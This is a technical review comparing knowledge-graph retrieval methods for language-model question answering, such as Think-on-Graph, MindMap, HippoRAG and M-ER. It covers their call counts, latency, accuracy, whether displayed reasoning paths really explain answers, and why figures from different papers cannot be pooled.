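Missing facts make an adaptive search longer. Plan-on-Graph looks for another route when a path breaks, and El Khatib and Difallah found that it used more calls and tokens as they removed triples. In comparisons on incomplete graphs, it averaged 17.7 calls on CWQ and 13.7 on WebQSP, while Explore-over-Graph used 21% and 33% fewer. Chen and colleagues had counted 13.3 and 9.0 calls for Plan-on-Graph on the complete graph. If the two set-ups are comparable, the missing facts increased its calls by about a third on CWQ and about half on WebQSP.

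Explore-over-Graph's use of the language model stayed stable, but each question still took about 12 seconds. The language model took roughly 85% of that time, or 10 seconds. Scoring possible triples took 0.3 seconds, and graph queries, other lookups and text filtering took the rest. Training the embeddings beforehand took five hours on one A100 GPU.

The method also needs to know each entity's type. Wikidata records types directly. For Freebase, the researchers inferred them from relation names, so anything with a "film.film.directed_by" relation counts as a film. Explore-over-Graph therefore handles missing facts by relying more on the ontology.

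### Graphs built from text

An organisation with documents but no graph can have a language model extract one, without fixing a list of relations first. *HippoRAG* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses two prompts per passage, one to find named entities and one to write triples. It then adds "synonymy" edges between nodes whose names have similar embeddings, which helps when two passages use different names for the same thing.

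To answer a question, the model extracts its entities and software links each to the most similar node. A method called Personalized PageRank then spreads probability outwards from those nodes. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) gives the update that the successor system, HippoRAG 2, uses:

v(next) = (1 − d) × s + d × v × T

Here v holds the current probability of each node, s holds the starting probabilities, T divides each node's probability among its neighbours, and d controls how much of it moves on. Gutiérrez and colleagues set their equivalent of d to 0.5.

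Suppose a search starts with half the probability on Arthur Miller and half on Lucian. Miller is linked to Shakespeare and Ibsen, and Lucian to Shakespeare and Socrates. After one update, Ibsen and Socrates each have 0.125, and Shakespeare has 0.25 because he receives a share from both Miller and Lucian. The system scores each passage by the entities it contains and gives the highest-scoring passages to the model.

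This search doesn't use relation names, so HippoRAG, unlike Think-on-Graph, can work without a schema. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG ranked 89.1% of the relevant passages in its top five, compared with 68.2% for ColBERTv2, a strong text retriever. It led by less than three points on MuSiQue and was slightly behind on HotpotQA. Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute part of the large gain to 2WikiMultiHopQA's focus on entities.

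Think-on-Graph has also moved towards extracted graphs. In *Think-on-Graph 3.0*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the earlier versions' need for a ready-made graph limits their use on private or specialised material. The new version extracts a first graph from documents and refines it for each question. The system uses one prompt to draft an answer and another to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the system writes a narrower question, revises the relevant part of the graph and tries again. Nearly half of the questions needed three rounds.

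Its average exact-match score over three question sets was 45.3%, only slightly above HippoRAG 2 at 43.8% and ordinary passage retrieval at 41.5%. Think-on-Graph 2.0 scored 27.1% without a curated graph. When Wu and colleagues stopped the new system from rewriting the question, its score fell to 39.6%, below ordinary retrieval. Without graph revisions it scored 42.5%, so rewriting the questions helped more than revising the graph.

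### The cost of building a graph

With extraction, much of the work happens before the first question. HippoRAG prompts a model twice per passage, so the 11,656 passages in its MuSiQue collection require more than 23,000 calls. *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes a test of HippoRAG 2 that used passages of about 3,000 and 8,000 tokens to keep the number of extraction calls manageable. Think-on-Graph 3.0 took an average of 10.1 hours to build its graph for each question set, then 15 seconds to answer each question.

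Xiao and colleagues found that on MuSiQue, LightRAG, which extracts entities and relations, used 86.8 million tokens, while their own system, TERAG, used 3.0 million. TERAG saves tokens by extracting only names and concepts and linking those that appear in the same passage, so its graph has no named relations. TERAG answered 18.8% of the questions exactly, compared with 20.0% for LightRAG. BM25 scored 20.3% without a graph, so neither graph was worth building for this set. Xiao and colleagues also cite an estimate of $33,000 for indexing a larger collection, five gigabytes of legal documents.

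### How one relation gets several names

A model that extracts triples passage by passage has no fixed vocabulary of relations. It might extract "is prime minister of" from one article about Albanese, "leads" from another and "heads the government of" from a third. HippoRAG's MuSiQue graph has 107,448 distinct triples and apparently 21,714 distinct relation phrases, an average of about five triples per phrase. Wikidata used only about 1,800 relations in 2015.

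These variants could crowd out other routes in a search like Think-on-Graph's. With a beam width of 3, three names for the same relation could fill the beam. A query for one name would also miss facts stored under the others. HippoRAG's synonymy edges do not solve this because they connect entities, not relation phrases.

Software that merges similar phrases can make mistakes, because similar wording does not guarantee the same meaning. For example, "acquired" and "was acquired by" reverse who bought whom. In *Semantic Bundling*, Coscia, Hua and colleagues (2026) found that automatic deduplication in their text-to-graph system could merge relations that should stay apart or separate those that belong together. They kept the open wording because it is easier for people to read, but added a small fixed list of entity and relationship types.

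## Whether the displayed paths explain the answer

Readable relation names help people as well as models, because Think-on-Graph and MindMap both offer the user a path or a map along with the answer. Sun and colleagues call this "responsible reasoning", and Wen and colleagues say that MindMap's map reveals how the model reasoned. A user could take such a display to mean any of three things:

- Existence: every triple on the path is in the graph.
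- Support: the triples, if true, justify the answer.
- Causation: the model gave this answer because of the triples.

In the Canberra example, the path to Anthony Albanese exists in the graph. It fully supports "Albanese" as the prime minister, but the answer "the Labor Party" also requires a fact from the model's memory. It is harder to tell whether the path led the model to its answer, because a model that learned in training who governs Australia could give the same answer without any path.

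### What the designs guarantee

Think-on-Graph ensures that its stored paths exist in the knowledge graph, because the model chooses only among relations and entities returned by graph queries, and software assembles the triples. Whether the paths support the answer depends on the model's own judgement, since the sufficiency check lets it count what it remembers as well as what it has retrieved. In the Arthur Miller case, one of the three paths ran from Miller back to Miller and gave no support for the answer. No step in the design tests whether the paths led the model to its answer.

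MindMap guarantees less, because the user sees a map that the model wrote. The evidence comes from the graph, but the prompt also encourages the model to use its own knowledge, so it may add entities and links. Wen and colleagues mark these additions with red dashed lines in a diagram of the method. In a real answer, the prompt asks the model to label the source of each part of the map, so the labels are generated text too. Software could compare every link with the stored triples and flag those that don't match. Wen and colleagues don't report such a check or say how many links the model typically adds.

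An added link can be correct and useful. For the patient with yellow eyes, the model might name a suitable drug for cirrhosis that the graph lacks. But a user who thinks the whole map comes from a medical database will trust that link too much. Wen and colleagues also concede that a complex or obscure map may leave users unsure how the model reached its conclusion.

Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026) point out in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* that errors can also enter when a model rewrites retrieved facts into its answer. They propose checking the finished reply by splitting it into claims and comparing each with a graph. FLEEK, an existing system of this kind, labels claims as supported, unsupported or questionable. Such a check could find invented links in MindMap's map, though it would also flag true links that the graph lacks. It would not show which facts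 the model had relied on. PathHD's numbered citations have a similar limit, since software can confirm that a cited path exists but not that the model used it.

### Where Think-on-Graph's correct answers came from

Sun and colleagues examined the correct answers on CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA. About 20% relied on the model's memory alone, about 7% on both memory and paths, and the remaining 73% or so on the paths alone. The shares for ToG-R were almost the same.

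For the 20%, no displayed path explains the answer. Some of these answers probably came from searches that reached the maximum depth and fell back on the model's memory. An interface could label those as answers from memory, because the software has a record of the failed search. In other cases, the model may have accepted irrelevant paths as sufficient. The software cannot distinguish those answers from ones based on the graph.

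A model can combine a retrieved path with its own memory, as it did when asked which state is home to the team whose fight song is "Renegade". ChatGPT answered Florida with both plain and chain-of-thought prompting, apparently because Renegade is also the mascot of the Florida State Seminoles. Think-on-Graph found a triple linking the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model added from memory that they are from Pennsylvania. The path doesn't show which state the team is from, but the answer changed when the model received it, which is good evidence that the path caused the change.

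The 73% is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues don't explain how they decided where an answer came from. If they checked whether the answer appeared on a path, they measured whether the path supported the answer. The model might have given many of the same answers without the path.

On WebQSP, ChatGPT answered 63.3% of the questions correctly without a graph and 76.2% with Think-on-Graph. These shares add up to 139.5%, so ChatGPT must have answered at least 39.5% of the questions correctly both ways. That is just over half of Think-on-Graph's correct answers. If memory alone accounts for 20% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers, then the analysis credited at least another 32% wholly or partly to paths even though ChatGPT could also answer those questions without the graph. The paths may still have influenced these answers, but the analysis cannot show whether they did.

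### Paths that differ from the reference query

Sun and colleagues also compared the paths behind correct answers with the SPARQL queries that define the reference answers. They calculated

overlap = (relations found in both the paths and the query) ÷ (relations in the query),

counting each relation name once. On average, the overlap was complete for 30% of the correct answers and zero for 21%. The other half or so shared some relations with the query.

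Paths can overlap completely with the reference without explaining the answer, because the formula ignores entities and the order of the steps. One path in the Arthur Miller case ran from Lucian to Socrates to Parmenides, using "influenced by" twice. It contains no information about who influenced Miller, but it alone would score 100% if the reference query uses only that relation. Extra relations don't lower the score, so paths that Sun and colleagues describe as identical to the reference may contain irrelevant steps.

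Zero overlap has several possible explanations. Sun and colleagues take it as a sign that the system found a new route to the answer, which is plausible because a large graph often connects two entities in more than one way. Freebase can also store the same fact under several relation names, so a good path may show no overlap because it uses a different name from the query. Or the paths may be irrelevant and the answer may come from memory. The 21% with no overlap is close to the 20% answered from memory, so these could be largely the same questions, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many questions fall in both groups.

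A path that doesn't match the reference query may still be correct, but the mismatch is a reason to read it. Reading the path can show whether it supports the answer, but testing whether it caused the answer requires running the model again with different facts.

### The Phillie Phanatic's stadium

The Phillie Phanatic is the mascot of the Philadelphia Phillies, and the CWQ question about the team's spring training stadium names only the mascot. Think-on-Graph gave its highest score, 0.8, to this path:

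- (Phillie Phanatic, team mascot, Philadelphia Phillies)
- (Philadelphia Phillies, arena stadium, Bright House Field)

Because of an outdated triple, Think-on-Graph answered with the stadium's old name. ChatGPT without the graph answered "Spectrum Field", which Sun and colleagues treat as the correct answer.

The error is evidence that the triple influenced the answer. The model gave one name from memory and a different one after it received the triple, and the new name matched the triple exactly. If the graph had also contained "Spectrum Field", the name the model gave from memory, the answer would have been the same with or without the triple, and nobody could have told whether the path affected it.

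The path also made the fault easy to find. A person who suspects the answer has two triples to check and can correct the outdated one for every later question that uses it. An answer from the model's weights has no comparable path to inspect. Sun and colleagues illustrated this with one case but did not test how often people find such faults or how often the correction works.

Think-on-Graph suggests that the user ask a language model to correct the triple. This is risky because the model's answer may also be outdated, so a correction needs a current source outside the model. The stadium was already called BayCare Ballpark by July 2023, and replacing "Bright House Field" with ChatGPT's "Spectrum Field" would have swapped one outdated name for another.

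The path also supports its answer less well than Sun and colleagues suggest. The "arena stadium" relation is not specific to spring training, so a team's regular home ground would fit it equally well. The reference query instead uses two relations about training grounds and shares only "team mascot" with the path, an overlap of one-third. Here the mismatch points to a real gap in the path, which the model had to fill by knowing or guessing which stadium the Phillies use in spring.

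### Allowing the model to write only real paths

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, built a system, GCR, in which the model cannot write a path that is absent from the graph. Software first lists the paths of up to two hops from the topic entities. It stores them in a trie, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B then writes a path one token at a time, and the software blocks every token that would leave the tree:

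P(path | q) = Π P(wᵢ | q, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) × C(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, wᵢ is the i-th token of the path, and Π means multiplying over all the tokens. C is 1 if the text so far is the beginning of a stored path and 0 if it isn't. After "Canberra, capital of", the model can write "Australia" but not "New Zealand", no matter how high a probability it assigns to "New Zealand".

GCR restricts the model only while it generates a path. The model then writes a candidate answer freely, and one call produces ten paths with a candidate for each. A second model, such as GPT-4o-mini, reads all ten and writes the final answer, also without restriction. GCR therefore guarantees that the paths exist in the graph, but not that they support the answer or led to it.

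Luo and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" if its path is in the graph, and by that definition GCR scores 100%. But a path can be in the graph without justifying the answer. In one of their own examples, GCR identified Niall Ferguson's wife by going from Ferguson to a child and from the child to another parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but two people who have a child together are not necessarily married, and the same route could lead to a former partner. A path that relies on an outdated triple, such as the Bright House Field path, would also count as faithful.

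Luo and colleagues also removed the constraint and let the model write any path. Accuracy on CWQ barely changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that was in the graph. The rest had a partly or wholly invented explanation. Accuracy fell on WebQSP, so the constraint can improve answers as well as paths.

One unconstrained path gave the birthplace of the American football player JaMarcus Russell as Tampa, but the model correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", which it cannot have derived from that path. With the constraint, the displayed path correctly led to Mobile and the model gave the same answer, but it may still have answered from memory.

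The second model evidently rejects many of the first model's candidates, since precision on CWQ fell from 61.1% to 32.8% without it. A user who sees all ten paths will therefore also see paths to answers that the system rejected.

### Changing the facts to see whether the answer changes

The most direct way to test whether the displayed paths caused the answer is to change the facts in the prompt. Removing them is simplest, but the result can be ambiguous. In the comparison on incomplete graphs, for example, Think-on-Graph with GPT-3.5 lost only about nine points on CWQ when 40% of the triples on the paths to known answers were missing. For the questions it still answered correctly, the system may have found other paths, or the model may have answered from memory.

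*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about Wikidata. Each prompt contained 50 triples, including the answer path, which came from the reference query rather than a search. Canedo then replaced all 50 triples with those of an unrelated question. The scores are F1, calculated from the words that the answer shares with the reference answer.

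| Facts in the prompt | Model told to use only these facts | Model allowed to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct set | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's set | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The figures are best compared within each column, because the two instructions produced replies in different formats and the scoring software parsed one format better than the other. The 0.299 also comes from a slightly different prompt, which told the model to answer as best it could.

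When the model was told to use only the supplied facts, swapping them removed almost every correct answer. This instruction makes it much more likely that a correct answer came from the graph. It also stops the model from filling gaps from its own knowledge, as its score of 0.035 with no facts shows.

Models that could use their own knowledge kept 37% of their score when every fact in the prompt was about something else. With these irrelevant facts, F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. Think-on-Graph and MindMap both let the model use its own knowledge, so they too can display an irrelevant path beside a correct answer. The risk depends on the model, as GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the irrelevant facts and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.027.

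Canedo also ran the opposite test with four of the models, keeping the answer path and replacing all the other triples with unrelated ones. F1 was 0.579 before the change and 0.583 after it. It also barely changed on the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided. The two tests are good evidence that a path can cause an answer when the model cannot answer from memory. The evidence is limited because swapping the whole set removes the right facts and adds wrong ones at the same time, and the wrong ones are unrelated to the question rather than contradictory.

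The models' own citations are a less reliable guide. The models were told to use only the supplied facts and to cite the triples behind each answer, but about 15% of the cited triples did not match any in the prompt. When Canedo had the models list their evidence before answering, the share of matching citations rose by 2.8 percentage points, but F1 fell by 0.021. This suggests that citation accuracy and answer quality are partly separate.

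Contradictory facts are a harder test because the model has to choose between the prompt and its memory. Canedo cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which triples inserted to mislead the model cut the F1 score of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%. That system's answers evidently depend on its graph, so anyone who can edit the graph can change them.

Editing a premise is most informative when the edit changes the correct answer. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports tests that changed one premise at a time in small artificial graphs, using a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. At the last checkpoint listed, the model was right 96.81% of the time if the edit left the answer unchanged, but only 20.87% if the edit changed it. Earlier in training, the figures were 79.42% and 62.61%, so the model became less responsive to answer-changing edits as it improved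 on the others. The researchers caution that the edited graphs may have been harder for the model. The system is also very different from Think-on-Graph, but the same kind of test would work on both.

A system could also test a single answer this way. After the model answers "Albanese", the system could replace his name in the displayed triple with an invented one and ask again. If the new reply gives the invented name, the answer depends on the triple. If the reply is still "Albanese", the model relied on its memory or detected the conflict. The test would add one call to Think-on-Graph's maximum of 22, but would double the number of calls in a system that normally makes one.

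## How accuracy and latency compare

Basing an answer on a graph takes time, and few users would accept the wait unless the system was right more often. Most accuracy figures for Think-on-Graph and MindMap come from the teams that built them or from competitors. The 2025 pilot study by Yuan and colleagues, which tested MindMap on the Chinese pharmacists' exam, also re-implemented Think-on-Graph and ran both systems on the same small models.

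### Both systems on the same models

Yuan and colleagues tested six methods. The simplest, KGRAG, retrieves relevant facts and puts them straight into the prompt, so it is the closest of the six to single-pass grounding. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Llama-2-7B answered CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and Qwen1.5-7B answered the rest. Each of the six medical rows covers about 500 questions from a collection of Chinese exams.

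| Question set | Model alone | Fact retrieval | Think-on-Graph | MindMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 39.1 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 51.1 |
| Medical, postgraduate | 61.0 | 76.1 | 72.8 | 78.1 |
| Medical, nursing | 75.6 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 82.6 |
| Medical, pharmacy | 63.9 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Medical, technology | 56.7 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| Medical, practitioner | 64.1 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 72.6 |
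| Medical, professional | 64.1 | 74.8 | 67.7 | 74.6 |
| ExplainCPE, specialised graph | 60.1 | 69.9 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| ExplainCPE, ill-matched graph | 60.1 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 56.9 |

MindMap beat Think-on-Graph by two to nine points in every row but the last. Plain fact retrieval also beat Think-on-Graph in those rows, and did about as well as MindMap. Across the six medical exams, the model alone averaged 64.2, Think-on-Graph 70.0, MindMap 75.8 and fact retrieval 76.5. MindMap's extra steps gave it a large advantage over fact retrieval only on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 60 more of the 700 questions correctly.

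The choice of models probably hurt Think-on-Graph. Lin and colleagues found that small models are bad at guiding a search, and Yuan and colleagues also compressed theirs to four bits per weight. But Think-on-Graph still scored below fact retrieval and MindMap with a larger model. On ExplainCPE with the specialised graph, Qwen2-72B scored 81.8 alone, 83.6 with Think-on-Graph, 87.9 with fact retrieval and 88.0 with MindMap. The choice of method made little difference with Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 69.8 alone and between 77.9 and 79.1 with each of the six methods.

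On the poorly matched graph, Think-on-Graph was the only one of the six methods to beat the model alone, by five questions out of 507. It may have avoided scoring below the model alone because, when a search fails, it discards its triples and has the model answer from its own knowledge. The other methods put whatever they find into the prompt.

The study has no running times or call counts, so it cannot show what any of these gains cost.

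### Graphs made from the exam questions

A more serious problem with the gains is that the graphs may contain the test answers. Yuan and colleagues had a language model extract most of their graphs from the question sets, and the example prompt they publish contains each question together with its correct answer. They don't say that they left out the test questions. If a question asks which drug treats a certain infection and the answer is penicillin, the extraction prompt would naturally produce a triple linking the infection to penicillin, and any system that retrieved this triple would have the answer.

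If so, the scores on CommonsenseQA, the medical exams and ExplainCPE with its specialised graph are all too high. Wen and colleagues had built the ill-matched graph for other questions, so it does not have this problem, and no method gained more than a point from it. But that graph also covers the exam poorly, so the experiment cannot show whether the specialised graph helped more because it contained leaked answers or because it covered the exam better.

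Because all the methods used the same graphs, their ranking is more reliable than the size of their gains. But even the ranking may favour simple retrieval, because a triple extracted from a question and its answer is likely to link the two directly, which leaves little need for multi-hop search.

The study's best evidence for repeated rounds has the same weakness. On the pharmacy exam, Qwen2-72B scored 90.2 alone, 92.2 with a simple pipeline that Yuan and colleagues designed, and 98.8 when they let the system backtrack and correct itself. Backtracking may have fixed that many errors, but repeatedly searching a graph that contained the answers would also produce a near-perfect score.

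### Conversations and Freebase questions

Using graphs appeared to worsen answers on CMCQA, the set of conversations between patients and doctors. Qwen1.5-7B had a BERTScore F1 of 69.0 without a graph. All six graph methods scored lower, from 68.5 for KG-GPT down to 65.5 for MindMap, with Think-on-Graph at 67.5. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the methods struggle to fit graph facts into a long conversation.

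The scores are weak evidence of harm, because Qwen2-72B also scored slightly lower than Qwen1.5-7B, at 68.8, despite being newer and ten times the size. A measure that cannot distinguish those two models is unlikely to detect better medical advice. Yuan and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers on four criteria. The versions without special reasoning instructions scored between 99 and 100 on all four, which left almost no room for differences between them.

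An appendix reports results on 500 questions each from WebQSP and CWQ. With Llama-2-7B, MindMap lowered accuracy on WebQSP from 43.3 to 30.8 but raised it on CWQ from 21.9 to 30.5. This fits MindMap's design, since its path search needs at least two entities and CWQ questions name two more often than WebQSP questions do.

The appendix lists Think-on-Graph at 75.8 and 58.9, far above MindMap, but Yuan and colleagues copied those scores from the original Think-on-Graph paper, which used ChatGPT. Even without a graph, ChatGPT beat Llama-2-7B by 20 points on WebQSP, so the appendix doesn't fairly compare the two methods.

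Another experiment supports using simple prompts. On ExplainCPE, Yuan and colleagues' own pipeline scored 73.3 when the prompt contained the retrieved facts and no special reasoning instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to 69.8, and asking for a mind map in MindMap's style lowered it to 59.5. The 59.5 is hard to reconcile with the 70.7 that the complete MindMap system scored on the same exam, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

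### M-ER and a timed test

In *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed Think-on-Graph against three newer search methods, including their own, M-ER. They ran all four on WebQSP with the model DeepSeek-V3. Their team is different from the one behind the pilot study.

M-ER is meant for entities with very many edges. To answer "What language did Jewish people speak?", a search has to start from a Freebase node with 5,308 edges. About 97% of them lead to individual people and only 25 to languages. M-ER explores such a node with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of partial paths and returns most often to the branches that have scored well:

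1. Software picks a branch of the tree to extend.
2. The language model reads the path so far and proposes what the next step should be.
3. Software compares this proposal with the real neighbours in the graph and keeps those whose embeddings are similar enough.
4. The model scores the extended path for correctness and relevance.
5. Software passes the score back up the tree, so that it affects the next choice of branch.

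The model writes a proposal instead of choosing from a list, so its prompt never has to contain thousands of candidates. The system repeats the cycle up to five times per question.

To pick a branch, the software computes

UCB1 = V + c × √(2 ln N ÷ n),

where V is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent and c is 0.5. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one branch averages 0.8 after three visits and another scored 0.6 on its only visit. The parent has then had four visits, and the formula gives 1.28 for the first branch and 1.43 for the second. The search tries the weaker branch again, in case its one score was unlucky. Think-on-Graph has no such mechanism, because a path that drops out of the beam never returns.

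The results include time and tokens per question. Generate-on-Graph lets the model fill in missing triples from memory, and MCTS-KBQA is an earlier tree-search method.

| System | Hits@1 | Seconds | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 77.3 | 9.33 | 679 | 326 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 76.2 | 9.79 | 548 | 406 |
| MCTS-KBQA | 74.7 | 9.97 | 892 | 629 |
| M-ER | 78.9 | 6.08 | 706 | 320 |

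M-ER was 35% faster than Think-on-Graph and answered about 27 more of the 1,639 questions correctly. The speed-up is more convincing than the accuracy gain, because 27 questions is a small margin for systems whose output varies from run to run.

Shorter replies cannot explain why M-ER was faster, although they largely explained the time saved by Plan-on-Graph. M-ER wrote almost the same number of tokens as Think-on-Graph, and MCTS-KBQA wrote nearly twice as many as Think-on-Graph but took only 7% longer. M-ER may have made fewer calls or spent less time on graph queries, but Yuan, Zhou and colleagues don't report the number of calls, so the cause is unclear.

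They also ran M-ER without a language model, choosing branches by text similarity alone. It scored 72.4 in 1.64 seconds. The model therefore added 6.5 points and about 4.4 seconds per question. (A second table in the same paper puts the score without a model at 73.5, which would make the gain 5.4 points.)

The paper ranks systems by "cost-effectiveness", which is Hits@1 divided by seconds. M-ER scores 13.0 and Think-on-Graph 8.3, but M-ER without a language model scores 44.1. The ratio favours speed so heavily that a system with 10% accuracy and a response time of 0.1 seconds would score 100. Users can't use it to decide whether six more points of accuracy are worth four more seconds.

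The test includes no times for CWQ, where longer searches would matter most. It also includes no results for DeepSeek-V3 answering by itself, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy the graph added to any of the four systems.

### Zero, one, nine and 66 calls on the same graph

*DotRAG* (Moore, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that make very different numbers of calls, though it does not test Think-on-Graph. Each method had the same graph, the same model (GPT-4o-mini) and the same limit of 10,000 tokens of evidence.

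Vector search finds the entities and relations whose text is closest to the question, with no model calls during retrieval. LightRAG makes one call to turn the question into keywords. HopRAG has the model judge which edges to follow at each hop. DotRAG, the researchers' own system, computes in advance which types of entity lie within three hops of every node. At each hop, the model picks a type to look for and writes a search phrase, and software searches only the entities that fit.

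The table covers two-hop questions about films (MetaQA) and academic papers (STaRK-MAG). Recall is the share of correct answers that appear among the retrieved entities. The call counts are for STaRK-MAG, and the STaRK-MAG times also include one-hop questions.

| Method | Calls | Recall, films | Seconds, films | Recall, papers | Seconds, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0 | 34.7 | 0.28 | 77.8 | 2.35 |
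| LightRAG | 1 | 34.2 | 2.71 | 67.5 | 4.38 |
| HopRAG | 66 | 31.8 | 82.2 | 64.4 | 156.9 |
| DotRAG | 8.7 | 97.8 | 6.72 | 85.1 | 12.9 |

HopRAG made 66 calls and still retrieved fewer correct answers than vector search, which made none. DotRAG made far fewer calls than HopRAG and did much better, especially on questions about films. Retrieval for 1,000 questions about papers cost $11.21 with HopRAG, $3.99 with DotRAG and $0.10 with LightRAG.

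Moore and colleagues also tested how much of DotRAG's success came from the model. When they replaced all the model's decisions with random ones, which required no calls, recall on two-hop film questions fell from 97.8 to 47.8, still higher than any rival's. When they kept the model but let it search the whole graph without regard to distance or type, recall fell to 36.2. The graph's structure therefore contributed at least as much as the calls on these questions. The model mattered more on three-hop questions, where random decisions cut recall from 63.5 to 13.9.

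Better retrieval also led to better final answers. On two-hop film questions, DotRAG's answers had an F1 of 83.9, compared with 20.0 for vector search. On one-hop questions, the scores were 82.5 and 63.3. DotRAG's advantage was smaller on a biomedical graph. Vector search retrieved more of the correct answers there, but DotRAG's final answers were still somewhat better, probably because its prompt contained less irrelevant text.

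But vector search is a weak version of single-pass grounding. Unlike SubgraphRAG's scorer, it ignores how far a triple is from the topic entity. Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar (2025) compared their system, DAGR, with a stronger one-call method, G-Retriever. DAGR splits the question into sub-questions, retrieves a subgraph and an answer for each in turn, merges the subgraphs and then answers the original question. This takes an average of 4.8 calls on CWQ and 4.3 on WebQSP.

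| Model that answers | System | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | G-Retriever | 52.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAGR | 54.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | G-Retriever | 54.6 | 76.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | DAGR | 58.1 | 77.4 |

Between three and four extra calls added about three points on the harder set and one on the easier set. Six and colleagues report no times, but latency probably grew faster than the number of calls, because DAGR sends the first call to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and such models typically generate a lot of text before answering.

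### Why figures from different papers cannot be pooled

The published measurements can't be combined into one table to find the best system, because even the figures for Think-on-Graph vary widely between papers. Liu and colleagues report three to six calls per question, and Stanic and colleagues report five to seven. On WebQSP, Sun and colleagues counted 11.2 calls and Chen and colleagues counted 15.9. Input tokens on WebQSP are 6,031 in one paper and 679 in another, and times are 63.1 and 9.33 seconds.

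Some of the differences have identifiable causes. Chen and colleagues used a deeper search, and Stanic and colleagues used small databases, where a search may reach the answer sooner. The estimate of three to six is harder to explain.

Agreement between papers can also be misleading, because their figures may come from the same source. Six and colleagues, like *Foresight-over-Graph*, appear to have copied Chen and colleagues' averages of 22.6 calls on CWQ and 15.9 on WebQSP. DAGR's 4.8 calls are a 4.7-fold reduction from 22.6, but only a threefold reduction from the 14.3 that Sun and colleagues measured. Six and colleagues also write that such iterative methods have no upper bound on calls, although Sun and colleagues give a formula for one.

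The 679 input tokens are the strangest figure. Chen and colleagues' averages are about 379 input tokens and 62 output tokens per call, so 679 would cover fewer than two calls. That is too few for a search with several pruning steps, each with its own instructions and worked examples. Perhaps Yuan, Zhou and colleagues counted a single call, but then its 326 output tokens would be about five times the average above. They may have shortened the prompts or counted only part of the text. They don't explain their method, so the 9.33 seconds may be the time for a rather different version of Think-on-Graph.

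Shorter replies explain part of the time gap. Chen and colleagues' version wrote 988 tokens per question in 63.1 seconds. At that speed, 326 tokens would take about 21 seconds. The remaining drop to 9.33 seconds would have to come from faster text generation, fewer calls or quicker graph queries.

Researchers also measure latency in different ways. Moore and colleagues leave the final answer out of both their times and their call counts. SubgraphRAG's published times cover only scoring triples, while Explore-over-Graph's 12 seconds cover the whole process. PathHD's two seconds are a median, which a few very slow questions barely affect.

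Think-on-Graph's reported accuracy varies less on WebQSP than on CWQ. On WebQSP, it scored 76.2 with ChatGPT in the original paper, 76.9 with GPT-3.5 in El Khatib and Difallah's comparison and 77.3 with DeepSeek-V3 in the M-ER paper. The corresponding CWQ scores are 57.1, 47.2 and 49.8, and Lin and colleagues report 65.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Different models explain some of the spread on CWQ, but the ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 scores differ by about ten points even though the two are essentially the same model.

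Even papers that quote results from the original Think-on-Graph paper can give different figures. For Think-on-Graph with ChatGPT, Yuan and colleagues cite 75.8 on WebQSP and 58.9 on CWQ, while Six and colleagues cite 76.2 and 57.1. The first pair belongs to ToG-R, the variant that chooses entities at random.

Readers also can't correct for differences between language models by assuming that newer or larger ones do better. M-ER scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (79.5) than with the much newer DeepSeek-V3 (78.9). Xiang and Wu describe "negative scaling" in Think-on-Graph and present their tournament method as a remedy. The term usually means that larger models do worse.

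### What WebQSP and CWQ can still measure

Some reference answers are outdated, which is another source of error. As with the Phillies' stadium, a system that searches Freebase can get credit for an outdated answer, while a model that gives the current one is marked wrong. On such questions, the tests exaggerate the benefit of using a graph.

Lenient scoring also makes the systems look more accurate than they are. M-ER scored 78.9 on Hits@1, but its F1, which penalises missing answers, was 72.2. It scored 85.2 when a correct answer could appear anywhere in the first ten. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues themselves describe this kind of measure as an upper bound on performance.

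The largest uncertainty is how well models do without a graph. The table shows Hits@1 or accuracy for models that answered from memory, using slightly different prompts.

| Model | WebQSP | CWQ | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.3 | 21.9 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4 | 28.1 | Yuan and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 63.3 | 37.6 | Sun and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 66.8 | 39.9 | Luo and colleagues |
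| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 54.1 | El Khatib and Difallah |
| GPT-4 | 67.3 | 46.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 55.6 | Liu and colleagues |

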